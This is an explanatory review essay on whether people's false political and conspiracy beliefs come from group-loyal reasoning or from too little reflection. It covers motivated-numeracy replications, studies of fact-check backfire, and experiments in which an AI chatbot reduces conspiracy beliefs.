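# Identity-protective cognition or evidence-based updating: how psychologists read AI persuasion results

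## What do the two accounts claim, and does better reasoning make people more accurate or more partisan?

Psychologists disagree about why people hold false beliefs on contested public questions, such as whether humans are warming the planet or whether gun bans reduce crime. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, holds that people use their reasoning to keep the beliefs that mark them as members of their group. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, psychologists also at Yale when they made their case, hold that people mostly reason too little, and that those who stop to think form more accurate beliefs. The dispute matters to anyone who hopes to change minds with evidence, and recent experiments in which a language model argues with people about conspiracy theories have added new evidence to it.

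Kahan calls the process identity-protective cognition, or politically motivated reasoning. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain it by the personal consequences of holding a belief. One voter's opinion about climate change affects neither policy nor temperatures, so being wrong does her no harm. But she can lose friends, trust and even work over it if the people around her treat it as a sign of whose side she is on. It is therefore rational for her to attend to evidence in whatever way keeps her in good standing with them. This is bad for the public, because a democracy in which everyone does it will be slow to agree on facts it needs. Kahan and colleagues add that few facts become signs of group loyalty. Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example, and good reasoners are more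 accurate on such questions.

But when people's answers to a question signal which group they belong to, good reasoners have the same incentive as everyone else to agree with their group, and they are better at justifying its position. Kahan therefore expects them to be the most partisan.

Pennycook and Rand, in *Lazy, not biased* (2019), call their position the classical reasoning account. They start from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation, and observe that people avoid deliberation because it takes effort. They measure who makes the effort with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people answer 10. People who do well on the test also do better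 on other tests of rational thinking and are less inclined to believe in the paranormal or in conspiracy theories. Pennycook and Rand expect the same people to judge political claims more accurately, whichever party a claim favors.

### How loyalty could bend the evidence

Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, puts his account in terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

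posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how strongly someone believes a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are how strongly she believes it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, which is the weight the evidence should carry. Bayes' theorem specifies how to update the odds using this ratio, but not how to determine the ratio. Kahan argues that the problem arises at this step, because she sets the ratio according to how crediting the evidence would affect her place in the group.

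Suppose someone is 80% sure of a claim, which is odds of 4:1. She then sees evidence that is four times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, a likelihood ratio of 1:4. Her updated belief depends on the ratio she actually uses.

| Ratio she uses | Posterior odds | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1:4, full weight | 1:1 | 50% |
| 3:4, discounted | 3:1 | 75% |
| 1:1, no weight | 4:1 | 80% |
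| 3:2, counted in favour of the claim | 6:1 | 86% |

The last row shows a backfire effect, in which a correction makes someone more convinced of the falsehood. How often this happens is a separate question.

Doubt about the source could produce the same fall from 80% to 75% without any group loyalty. Suppose a believer with no group at stake thinks a sound source would publish this report with probability 0.8 if the claim is false and 0.2 if it is true, while an unsound one would publish it half the time either way. If she puts the chance that the source is sound at 5 in 21, or about 24%, the report has a probability of 3/7 if the claim is true and 4/7 if it is false. That 3:4 ratio lowers her belief from 80% to 75%. An observer who sees only those two percentages cannot tell this source discounting from identity protection, so a small update does not prove an identity motive.

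Kahan recognises this sort of problem and illustrates it with imagined Democrats and Republicans who all read a study of climate change and give it the same likelihood ratio, 3:1 in favour of human causes. Daphne, a Democrat, starts at odds of 0.5:1 and moves to 1.5:1, going from disbelief to belief. Rita, a Republican, goes from 0.01:1 to 0.03:1 and remains a firm sceptic. Ron, another Republican, read the study years ago, so his prior already includes it and he does not move. A pollster who counted believers in each party before and after would find that the gap had widened, even though nobody was biased.

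Confirmation bias is harder to rule out. Someone with this bias bases the likelihood ratio on what she already believes, so she dismisses a report because its conclusion seems wrong to her. To an observer, this looks just like identity protection, since her group loyalties probably shaped her prior belief too. Kahan insists that the two are different and that many researchers conflate them.

His test is to keep the evidence the same, randomise which group's position it appears to support, and see whether people change the weight they give it. In one experiment, he and his colleagues showed everyone the same film of a demonstration. Some viewers believed the demonstrators opposed abortion, and others believed they were campaigning for gay rights. People with the same cultural outlook disagreed about whether the demonstrators had blocked passers-by or screamed at them, depending on which cause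 they thought the demonstration was for.

A sceptic could still object that viewers had prior beliefs about how each kind of protester behaves. Another of Kahan's experiments is less open to this objection. People with strong free-market sympathies rated the evidence for global warming as stronger after they had read about geoengineering, a technical remedy that would spare business from limits on emissions. The reading contained no evidence about whether the planet is warming, but it changed what accepting global warming would mean for people like them. Confirmation bias gives no reason to expect that change to affect how they rate the evidence.

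### Kahan's experiments on good reasoners

Kahan relies mainly on two experiments to argue that skill makes people more partisan, which the evidence so far does not show. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (Kahan, 2016) presents the earlier one, from 2013, as a case of people caught using their reasoning to protect an identity. A sample of 1,750 American adults took the three-question CRT and then said how far they agreed that it measures whether someone is reflective and open-minded. A control group was told only that psychologists think it does. The others were also told either that people who accept climate change score higher on it or that climate sceptics do.

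In the control group, liberals and conservatives rated the test alike. In the other two groups, each side rated the test as more valid when told that its own side scored higher, and the effect was about the same size on the left and the right. As Kahan had predicted, the split was wider among people who had themselves scored well, but only one of the two conditions shows this clearly. Among people told that sceptics score higher, the partisan gap was 28 percentage points (±19) larger for those with two right answers than for those with none. Among people told that believers score higher, it was 8 points (±11) larger, which could easily be chance. Kahan's explanation, which may be right but came after he saw the result, is that the claim about sceptics was less familiar and densely worded, so careless readers missed what it implied.

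An experiment on "motivated numeracy" made the idea famous. Kahan and colleagues tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their skill with quantitative information and their disposition to use it, and then asked them to interpret a small table of results. Some participants saw results for a new skin-rash cream. The counts below come from *Conditional probability experiment*, a statistics course page that reuses the problem.

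| | Rash got worse | Rash got better | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 25% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 16% |

The cream helped, since a quarter of the people who used it improved, compared with a sixth of those who didn't use it. Two shortcuts lead to the opposite answer. One is to look only at the top row, where 223 people got worse and 75 got better. The other is to look only at the first column, where 223 people got worse with the cream and 107 got worse without it. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream did harm and the shortcuts would make it seem to help.

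For the remaining participants, the rows were cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns were cities where crime rose or fell. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the same counts for this version: crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, and it rose in 107 cities without one and fell in 21. Proportionally, those figures favour the ban. Swapping the headings reversed the right answer, as before. Everyone therefore faced the same arithmetic, and only its political meaning varied.

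Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream version, more numerate people did better, whatever their politics. Among those at or above the 90th percentile in numeracy, 75% answered that version correctly, but only 57% answered the gun-control version correctly. Their score was lower because numeracy helped less when the correct answer favoured the other side. When it favoured their own side, highly numerate conservatives beat less numerate ones by 21 percentage points, and highly numerate liberals beat less numerate ones by 32. When it favoured the other side, the advantages were 3 and 11 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Kahan and colleagues infer that highly numerate people stopped at the shortcut when it gave a welcome answer and did the full calculation when it did not.

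The partisan gap in correct answers was 45 percentage points among the highly numerate and 25 among the less numerate. The case that skill widens the gap rests entirely on this 20-point difference, which has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

Participants had nothing to gain from a right answer, and some critics think this explains much of the result. Kahan reports that Khanna and Sood, who reran the gun-control task with payment for correct answers, found less partisan bias among numerate participants. Bullock and colleagues, who paid people for correct answers to factual quiz questions, concluded that the gap between the parties may be more illusory than real. Kahan replies that the paid answers are the artefact, because nobody pays citizens to be right about gun control and unpaid answers therefore better resemble political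 life. His reply is fair, but the payment result does little to separate the two accounts, since payment could as easily make people think harder as weaken the influence of loyalty on their answers.

### Fake headlines

Pennycook and Rand tested the question using fake news stories, which are plainly false. They reasoned that if deliberation serves partisanship, people with higher CRT scores should be more likely to believe invented stories that suit their side. Their two studies recruited a total of 3,446 participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

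In Study 1, 802 people rated the accuracy of 15 true and 15 false headlines, laid out like Facebook posts. A third of each set favored Democrats, a third favored Republicans and the rest were not political. Among people who preferred Hillary Clinton to Donald Trump, those with higher CRT scores tended to believe pro-Democratic fake news less (r = −.25). Among those who preferred Trump, the correlation between CRT score and belief in pro-Republican fake news was −.08, which is not statistically significant. In Study 2, with 2,644 people, the corresponding correlations were −.20 and −.14, both significant.

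High scorers also had better truth discernment, which is how much more accurate a person rates true headlines than false ones, so they were not just doubting everything. This held both for headlines that suited their side and for those that did not. The correlations with CRT score are modest, between .10 and .28 in Study 1.

Perhaps the most informative analysis in the paper compares headlines instead of people. For each political headline, Pennycook and Rand calculated how strongly CRT score correlated with belief, then tested which features of the headlines predicted that correlation. Plausibility, as rated by a separate group of people, accounted for most of the variation (correlations of .80 among Clinton supporters and .82 among Trump supporters). High scorers believed implausible headlines less, and plausible ones more, than low scorers did. How far a headline favoured one party made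 no significant difference.

This is strong evidence against the idea that clever people reason their way into false beliefs that suit their side, but weaker evidence against identity protection in general. Kahan's test requires changing which side the same evidence favors, but each headline's political slant was fixed. Pennycook and Rand also found that people were better at telling true from false among headlines that suited their side, and they count this against motivated reasoning. However, discernment is the difference between ratings of true and false headlines, so a tendency to believe anything that suits one's side would cancel out. Supporters of each candidate did show this tendency with fake stories, rating those that suited their side as more accurate than those that suited the other. Pennycook and Rand suggest that this may come from different prior beliefs about what is plausible.

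They offer two ways to reconcile their results with Kahan's. The first is that careful thought helps only when people know enough about the subject. An ordinary reader can see that a headline is far-fetched, but cannot check a climate model however hard she thinks. The second, which they credit to Kahan, is that asking people to judge accuracy may have made them think more analytically than they do when they read news at home.

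### Repeating the numeracy experiment

The numeracy result has not held up well, which weakens the case that both camps are right, each about its own kind of material. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) list one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced it, six that failed and three with mixed results. Their classification is open to argument. They count *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) as mixed, but Persson and other co-authors wrote in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* that a preregistered replication had failed to find the pattern. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration. They report reproducing the effect, but they did not find greater polarisation among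 the most numerate, which is the finding that would suggest better reasoning makes people more partisan.

Kahan's defence concerns who took part in the studies. When Ballarini and Sloman reported a failure to replicate in 2017, a guest post on the blog of his Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether their study, which was designed to test a debiasing strategy, was a convincing replication. On Andrew Gelman's blog (2018), Kahan later described his exchange with a team that had reported such a failure. A co-author there conceded that their sample could have been larger and included more conservatives, but said the work had still lowered his confidence in the general rule.

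Kahan has a broader objection, to Mechanical Turk itself. Its workers lean left, they have taken part in about 300 studies on average, and some disguise their nationality to qualify. Conservatives who choose to work there may differ from conservatives elsewhere. He made this argument in 2016, before *Lazy, not biased* appeared, but it applies to that paper's whole sample. Pennycook and Rand answer that heavy internet users are the people who encounter fake news. Both sides cite a 2014 comparison of samples by Krupnikov and Levine. Kahan uses it to show that Mechanical Turk workers respond differently in studies of this kind, while Pennycook and Rand use it to show that they are reasonably reliable.

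Stagnaro and colleagues tried to meet the objection by recruiting 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel drawn at random from the US population, after one of the original authors had confirmed that it was representative enough. They used the original numbers and extended the task to five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. Participants were 9 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy also improved accuracy, almost equally for welcome answers (a coefficient of 0.111) and unwelcome ones (0.110). On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was if anything reversed, with the partisan effect appearing among the less numerate.

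Rand is a party to the dispute, but the study was preregistered, was twice the size of the original and used the kind of sample Kahan had asked for. On present evidence, numeracy probably does not make people more partisan readers of data, at least as a general rule. Pennycook and other colleagues later reported that better reasoners are more divided on only a few contested science topics, and advised educators to concentrate on basic science literacy and critical thinking.

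The study that contradicts the numeracy claim still found the 9-point effect of politics, but Tappin, Pennycook and Rand questioned in 2021 whether this effect reflects identity. When a conservative reads that a gun ban cut crime, the result is both bad for her side and contrary to what she already believed. Changing the column headings changes both at once. If she trusts the table less because it conflicts with everything else she has heard, she is relying on her prior beliefs, and the original experiment cannot distinguish this from protecting her standing. Yu and Opfer's results support this concern. Among 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers, they found motivated numeracy when they sorted people by prior attitude to gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity. However, their participants got the problem right only half the time, no better than guessing.

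Stagnaro and colleagues asked people for their position on the topic before showing them the table, so the researchers could control for prior belief in their analysis. People were still 8 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, and 6 points more likely when it suited their prior belief. The researchers take this as support for some form of motivated processing. The 8-point estimate could be too high, because a stated position is only a rough measure of what a person already believes, and the effect of whatever it misses may be counted as an effect of politics. The estimate could also be too low if, as Kahan argues, group loyalty helped form the prior belief, because controlling for that belief would then remove part of loyalty's effect.

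## Do corrections make people believe falsehoods more strongly?

If loyalty to a group can change how much weight people give to evidence, a correction might make sufficiently loyal people believe a falsehood more strongly. After 2010, many journalists came to think that corrections usually have this effect. They got the idea from one set of experiments, in which the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler put corrections into news stories.

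### Corrections in mock news articles

In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) studied undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest, 130 in autumn 2005 and 197 in spring 2006. The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. For some students, chosen at random, the article then corrected the claim. All the students then rated their agreement with the false belief on a five-point scale.

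In the 2005 article, President Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The correction reported the CIA's conclusion that Iraq had neither stockpiles of illicit weapons nor a programme to make them when the United States invaded. In 2006 the researchers ran a simplified version of the experiment and added two topics. One was Bush's claim that his tax cuts had helped raise government revenue. The other was a suggestion by the Democrats John Kerry and John Edwards that Bush had banned stem-cell research. He had limited federal funding for the research but had not banned it.

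| Topic | Students inclined to believe the claim | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi weapons, 2005 | Conservatives: agreement 32% without the correction, 64% with it | 22% without, 13% with |
| Iraqi weapons, 2006 | Conservatives: the correction reduced belief | No clear change |
| Tax cuts, 2006 | Conservatives: 36% without, 67% with | 31% without, 28% with |
| Stem cells, 2006 | Liberals: no significant change | The correction reduced belief |

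Corrections backfired twice among conservatives, while liberals resisted one correction without it backfiring. A further experiment, on a claim in a Michael Moore film, found no notable effect. In total, corrections backfired in two of five attempts.

Nyhan and Reifler considered whether conservatives distrusted the press. They answered that distrust should lead people to ignore a correction, whereas these students came to believe the falsehood more strongly. In terms of likelihood ratios they are right, with one exception. If a reader thinks a newspaper would be equally likely to print the correction whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1:1 and the reader's belief should stay the same. The exception is a reader who thinks the paper is *more* likely to print the correction if it is false. In 2006 the researchers also varied whether the article came from the New York Times or Fox News.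 This made no detectable difference, although they concede that changing the name at the top of the page may have been too subtle. Their explanation is that people mentally argue against unwelcome information, and can finish with more arguments for their old view than they started with.

The first study had only 33 conservatives, so the jump from 32% to 64% comes to roughly five people. The 2005 question also combined two claims, that Iraq had possessed the weapons and that Saddam had managed to hide or destroy them just before the troops arrived. A student who already believed Iraq had been armed, and then read that it had no stockpiles at the invasion, had a new reason to think Saddam had hidden or destroyed them. Her agreement with the combined statement could rise without her becoming any surer that Iraq had possessed the weapons. The 2006 question dropped the part about hiding and destroying,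 and the backfire disappeared. Nyhan and Reifler list the simpler wording as one possible reason, alongside the war's declining importance to conservatives and the Bush administration's own retreat from the weapons argument.

### The search for more backfire

Wood and Porter (2016) tested for the backfire effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. They told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that they had expected to find it on both the left and the right. They also said they had tried hard to provoke it by testing the most controversial statements they could find at the height of the presidential primaries. The final version of their paper reports five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, in which no correction backfired.

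An earlier version, with 8,100 people and 36 issues, found a backfire on only one issue, Iraq. Wood and Porter reproduced it with a convoluted question but not with a simpler one. This suggests that the 2005 result was more than a fluke among 33 students, but that it depended a good deal on how the researchers phrased the question.

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) also found no backlash in three large survey experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, even under conditions that should favour it in theory. More recently, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, a team that includes Nyhan and Reifler, studied the myth of widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Few beliefs seem more closely tied to a party, yet even Trump's supporters changed their views about fraud claims when the researchers showed them fact-checks.

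Measurement error probably accounts for some of the reported backfires. People asked the same question twice seldom give the same answer, and someone who happened to answer low the first time will tend to answer higher the second. If a correction came in between, the rise looks like backfire. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, using two groups of online participants (388 and 532 people). Everyone rated 21 false statements from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later, but only about half received corrections.

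No statement backfired more often among people who saw the correction than among those who did not. Statements that people answered less consistently seemed to backfire more often (the correlations between a statement's reliability and its backfire rate were −.61 and −.73). Neither a statement's importance to people nor how strongly they had believed it predicted backfire, although both should if people are defending a worldview. An earlier review by some of the same researchers covered 72 measures from 31 studies. Half of the measures consisted of a single question, and these produced 81% of the reported backfires.

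This explanation fits before-and-after studies best. Nyhan and Reifler compared randomly assigned groups, where noise doesn't systematically push conservatives in one direction but can still make two small groups differ by chance.

### Fact-checks of Donald Trump

The two teams, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, then worked together on *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*. They chose the 2016 presidential campaign because party loyalties are strongest during campaigns. Their first experiment used Trump's convention speech, which described a country overrun by rising crime. Some participants read a news article about the speech, and others read the same article with a fact-check citing official figures on the long fall in violent crime. In two other versions, Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejected the figures after the fact-check, and in one of these he also said the FBI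 should not be trusted. The researchers recruited 1,203 people through the polling firm Morning Consult and 2,983 through Mechanical Turk.

Trump supporters in the Morning Consult sample rated whether crime had risen on a five-point scale. They averaged 4.17 after reading the uncorrected article and 3.31 after reading the fact-check, a fall of 0.86 points, compared with 0.61 among Clinton supporters. With Manafort's objections added, Trump supporters still averaged only about 3.6.

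When the article included the fact-check, however, these readers rated it less accurate and less fair, and their rating of the accuracy of federal crime statistics fell from 3.0 to 2.7 on a four-point scale. Nyhan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that motivated reasoning can coexist with updating. It may be, but a reader with no party loyalty would react similarly, because she should trust a source less when it reports something she thinks improbable. The imagined reader whose belief fell only to 75% because she doubted the source should also have come away trusting that source less, at 17% instead of 24%.

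The second experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate, when Trump said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half the participants then read that unemployment had fallen in both states. False beliefs about jobs in those states declined by 0.54 points among Trump supporters and 0.34 among Clinton supporters, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

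Neither experiment changed what people thought of Trump. Five days after the debate, his supporters who had seen the fact-check were somewhat less likely to say he had won, but they liked him as much as before and were just as likely to vote for him. Wood and Porter told Poynter that their corrections had not changed anyone's policy preferences either.

An unchanged vote after a correction need not mean that the voter resisted the facts. Someone who backs Trump for his views on taxes can accept that crime has fallen and reasonably still vote for him. Evidence about crime has a likelihood ratio for claims about crime, but not for the question of whom to support, which depends on what else a voter knows and what she wants from a president. These results also don't show that facts never affect votes, because the researchers tested one correction at a time, late in a campaign, on a candidate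 already notorious for exaggeration.

People can also protect an attitude more subtly, by accepting a fact but explaining it in a way that suits their side. Other researchers have seen partisans do this when they assign blame for the state of the economy. Nyhan and colleagues looked for it by asking people why crime had changed. The fact-check did not make Trump supporters more likely to favour explanations that suited their side, such as tougher policing.

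### Why corrected falsehoods survive

In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still said that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) argues that backfire effects, in which corrections strengthen false beliefs, do not explain why such beliefs last. He says others stretched the finding he reported with Reifler far beyond what the two had claimed, and he now thinks backfire is extremely rare. He concludes that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, though meta-analyses find smaller gains on real political questions, and publication bias may inflate even those.

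One of Nyhan's explanations is that the gains from corrections fade. After Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he had been born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. Corrections also rarely reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of those who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Politicians and allied media also keep repeating the false claim to their followers. Nyhan therefore wants fact-checkers to put more pressure on politicians, and notes that false beliefs about Obama's birthplace seem to have declined after Trump disowned the story in 2016.

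None of this requires people to reject evidence they see, so the persistence of false beliefs supports the identity-protective account less than it first appears to. But the part about politicians fits both readings. Nyhan says that messages from a party's leaders may encourage motivated reasoning, or may just shape what their followers already believe when the correction arrives. A voter who hears a claim fifty times from people she trusts, and its refutation once, has reason to doubt the refutation whether or not she cares about fitting in.

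### How much weight the correction received

Corrections rarely backfire, which refutes the boldest claim about partisans, that facts generally strengthen their existing beliefs. Kahan's account never depended on that claim, since people who merely discount unwelcome evidence still move in the right direction.

Equal movement by both parties is also weak evidence that they gave a correction equal weight. Suppose a typical Democrat is 20% sure of some false claim and a typical Republican is 60% sure. Both read a correction and fall by 10 points, so their lines on a graph are parallel. The Democrat's odds have gone from 1:4 to 1:9, which means she used a likelihood ratio of 4:9. The Republican's have gone from 3:2 to 1:1, a noticeably weaker ratio of 2:3. If he had given the correction the same weight as she did, he would have fallen 20 points, to 40%.

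It is just as hard to interpret a correction that moves some people more than others. Nyhan and colleagues report that responses to Wood and Porter's corrections differed in size by ideology on about 80% of the issues, and they call this widespread evidence of motivated reasoning. But differences in starting beliefs or in trust in the source could produce the same pattern. Most of these experiments also record agreement on a short scale, so researchers can't work out what odds people gave each claim.

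The results favour the expectation, shared by Pennycook and Rand, that ordinary people will revise a false belief when someone shows them good evidence. They provide little evidence about whether thinking harder causes the revision. Kahan could object that many of the corrected facts were not signs of group membership, since a Trump supporter loses no friends by admitting that Ohio has gained jobs. That objection would be more persuasive if he said in advance which facts count. Wood and Porter picked polarised issues because they expected resistance to corrections there, and a person's position on election fraud is surely a sign of group membership.

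Manafort's denial comes closest to Kahan's test, which changes only what the evidence means for the group. In both samples, the same fact-check moved Trump supporters about a third less when Manafort's objections followed it. The pattern among Clinton supporters was less consistent, and the difference between Trump and Clinton supporters is not statistically significant when measured against people who read the uncorrected article. Even a clear difference would have had two possible explanations, because Manafort both told Trump supporters where their side stood and gave them a reason to doubt the figures.

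## Do AI dialogues reduce conspiracy beliefs because of the evidence they give?

Everyone who saw a correction in Nyhan's experiments or in Wood and Porter's read the same text, whatever their reasons for believing the claim. A language model can instead respond to each person's reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used one to argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. Many psychologists hold that such beliefs resist evidence because they satisfy psychological needs. Costello and colleagues suspected that believers had never seen evidence that was strong enough and addressed their particular beliefs.

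Each participant described a conspiracy theory she found credible and the evidence that had convinced her. An AI model condensed her account into a single statement, and she rated her confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). She then had three rounds of written conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and rated the statement again. A randomly assigned control group talked to the model about something unrelated. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) reproduces the model's instructions. They gave the model the participant's theory, rating and reasons, and told it to talk her out of the belief in simple language, starting from her own reasoning.

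The dialogues reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. They also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that participants had not discussed. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Costello and colleagues conclude that many believers will revise their views if the evidence is good enough, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their motives keep them from accepting it.

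In June 2026, *Science* warned readers about problems with the data in the paper it had published. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis did not screen participants in the way the paper described, and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues told the journal that a corrected analysis matched the original results in direction, significance and substantive size. On 29 September they released a corrected archive, with screened samples of 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The corrected abstract reports 2,044 believers with complete data, compared with 2,190 in the original. It still reports a fall in belief of about 20% and an effect at two months. *Science* does not appear to have published the correction yet.

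Those checks all come from the original team, so results from other researchers matter more. Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, though the article, *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, gives no figures. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate European team, tested the method on conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7 points after a conversation with an AI and rose by about 1 point in the control group. The data errors therefore give little reason to doubt that the dialogues work, but it is harder to establish why they work.

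### Taking the conversation apart

Believers might become less convinced because of the AI's evidence, because they trust a machine to be impartial, or because it is patient and polite. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first study had 1,290 participants and their second had 903. All participants started at 50 or higher on the belief scale, and the average starting score was just over 80.

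| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **Study 1** | |
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| AI argues without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Study 2** | |
| Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
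| One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| Dialogue on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only the AI that argued without facts did clearly worse than the standard one. It still told people that their theory was false, but it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Instead, it told stories, and in 91% of its opening messages it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. This may have irritated some participants, which would make facts look more important than they are. The researchers' analysis of the messages gives little support to this explanation, because factual rebuttal was associated with larger falls in belief, while appeals to empathy had at most a weak association with smaller ones. But the fact-free AI also stopped citing sources and experts, so the experiment cannot separate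 the effect of the facts from the effect of the cited authorities.

Two more versions of the experiment checked how belief was measured. The statement that participants rated often included their own evidence, so they might have lowered their rating because one detail was wrong while still believing the theory. When the researchers left those details out of the statement, belief fell by 13.3 points. In the other version, they asked for the first rating before participants had set out their evidence in full, and belief fell by 10.3 points.

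Wardle and colleagues raise the possibility that the AI's conversational style may have helped persuade people. In the 2024 transcripts, they found that the AI often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that relies on open questions and affirmation, without being explicitly told to. However, the AIs that were told to be brief or only to inform did much less to build rapport, and they persuaded people about as well.

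"About as well" is imprecise here, because the first study had a good chance of detecting a change only if it removed more than half of the standard effect. If politeness or apparent neutrality accounted for a third of the effect, the study would probably have missed it, although most of the altered versions did at least as well as the original. In the second study, the researchers estimate that a single message kept 79% of the effect of a full dialogue, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Together, the studies provide good evidence that a large effect requires factual argument, but weaker evidence that nothing else contributes.

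Most participants still believed their theory at the end. In the second study, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the standard dialogue, and 23% of those who began above the midpoint finished below it. Someone whose confidence matched these averages would have gone from odds of about 4:1 to about 2:1, which implies a likelihood ratio of only about 1:2 for everything the AI said. The evidence against a theory such as a faked Moon landing surely deserves more weight than that, but source discounting could explain such a small update as easily as identity protection could.

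These experiments also do not confirm the classical reasoning account's prediction that thinking harder is what changes minds. *Just the Facts* tests this indirectly with 623 people from the first 2024 experiment who later filled in a questionnaire about their willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence. The dialogue had worked better on those who scored higher, by 3.7 points for each standard deviation. But in a Bayesian version of the analysis, the data were about equally probable with or without such a link. Participants also filled in the questionnaire 12 days after the dialogue, when those who had changed their minds may have begun to think of themselves as open-minded. A direct test would have to vary how much participants deliberate over the same evidence.

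Since facts matter, it is unclear how AI dialogues could reduce belief in conspiracy theories that are only days old, when there are few facts to cite. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one with 472 people just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and one with 1,042 people after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, an AI dialogue reduced belief by about 7 points more than a conversation about something else. It also reduced belief more than a fixed list of the known facts did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points respectively.

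Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied somewhat less on factual rebuttal than it does with older theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. Pointing out that a theory has no support is still a reason to believe it less, so this can count as evidence in a broad sense. But the questions and the advice to wait may have had an effect of their own, and the experiment had no fact-free version to test this. Two months later, people who had argued with the AI about the first attempt on Trump were less suspicious about a second one, but the dialogues about Kirk made no detectable difference to later beliefs about an attack on a church.

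### Who seems to be talking

If people defer to AI as an impartial authority, the content of its arguments may matter less than it seems to. *Just the Facts* combined three experiments, with 2,594 people, to test whether the effect depended on trust in AI. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale added about 2 points to the effect, but people with low trust still moved by about 11 points, a pattern that source discounting predicts.

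In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 participants talk to an AI but told some of them that they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points overall, and what participants were told about the source made no significant difference. The deception only partly worked. In the "expert" group, 45% of participants later wrote something that showed they thought they had talked to a person, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

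Ballot and colleagues found the opposite of what they had predicted. Participants' belief fell by almost 6 points more when they believed they were discussing COVID-19 with a human, such as a journalist or a student, than when they knew it was an AI. The researchers suggest that people have grown warier of AI, especially on health. They excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. This may have removed some of the more suspicious participants from one group only, although those excluded had started with similar beliefs to the rest.

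Neither experiment suggests that the dialogues work because people revere machines. Ballot and colleagues' result suggests that the same kind of argument can be more or less persuasive depending on who seems to be making it, even when its implications for anyone's group stay the same. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and this statistically accounted for much of the difference in persuasion.

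### Beliefs that mark a group

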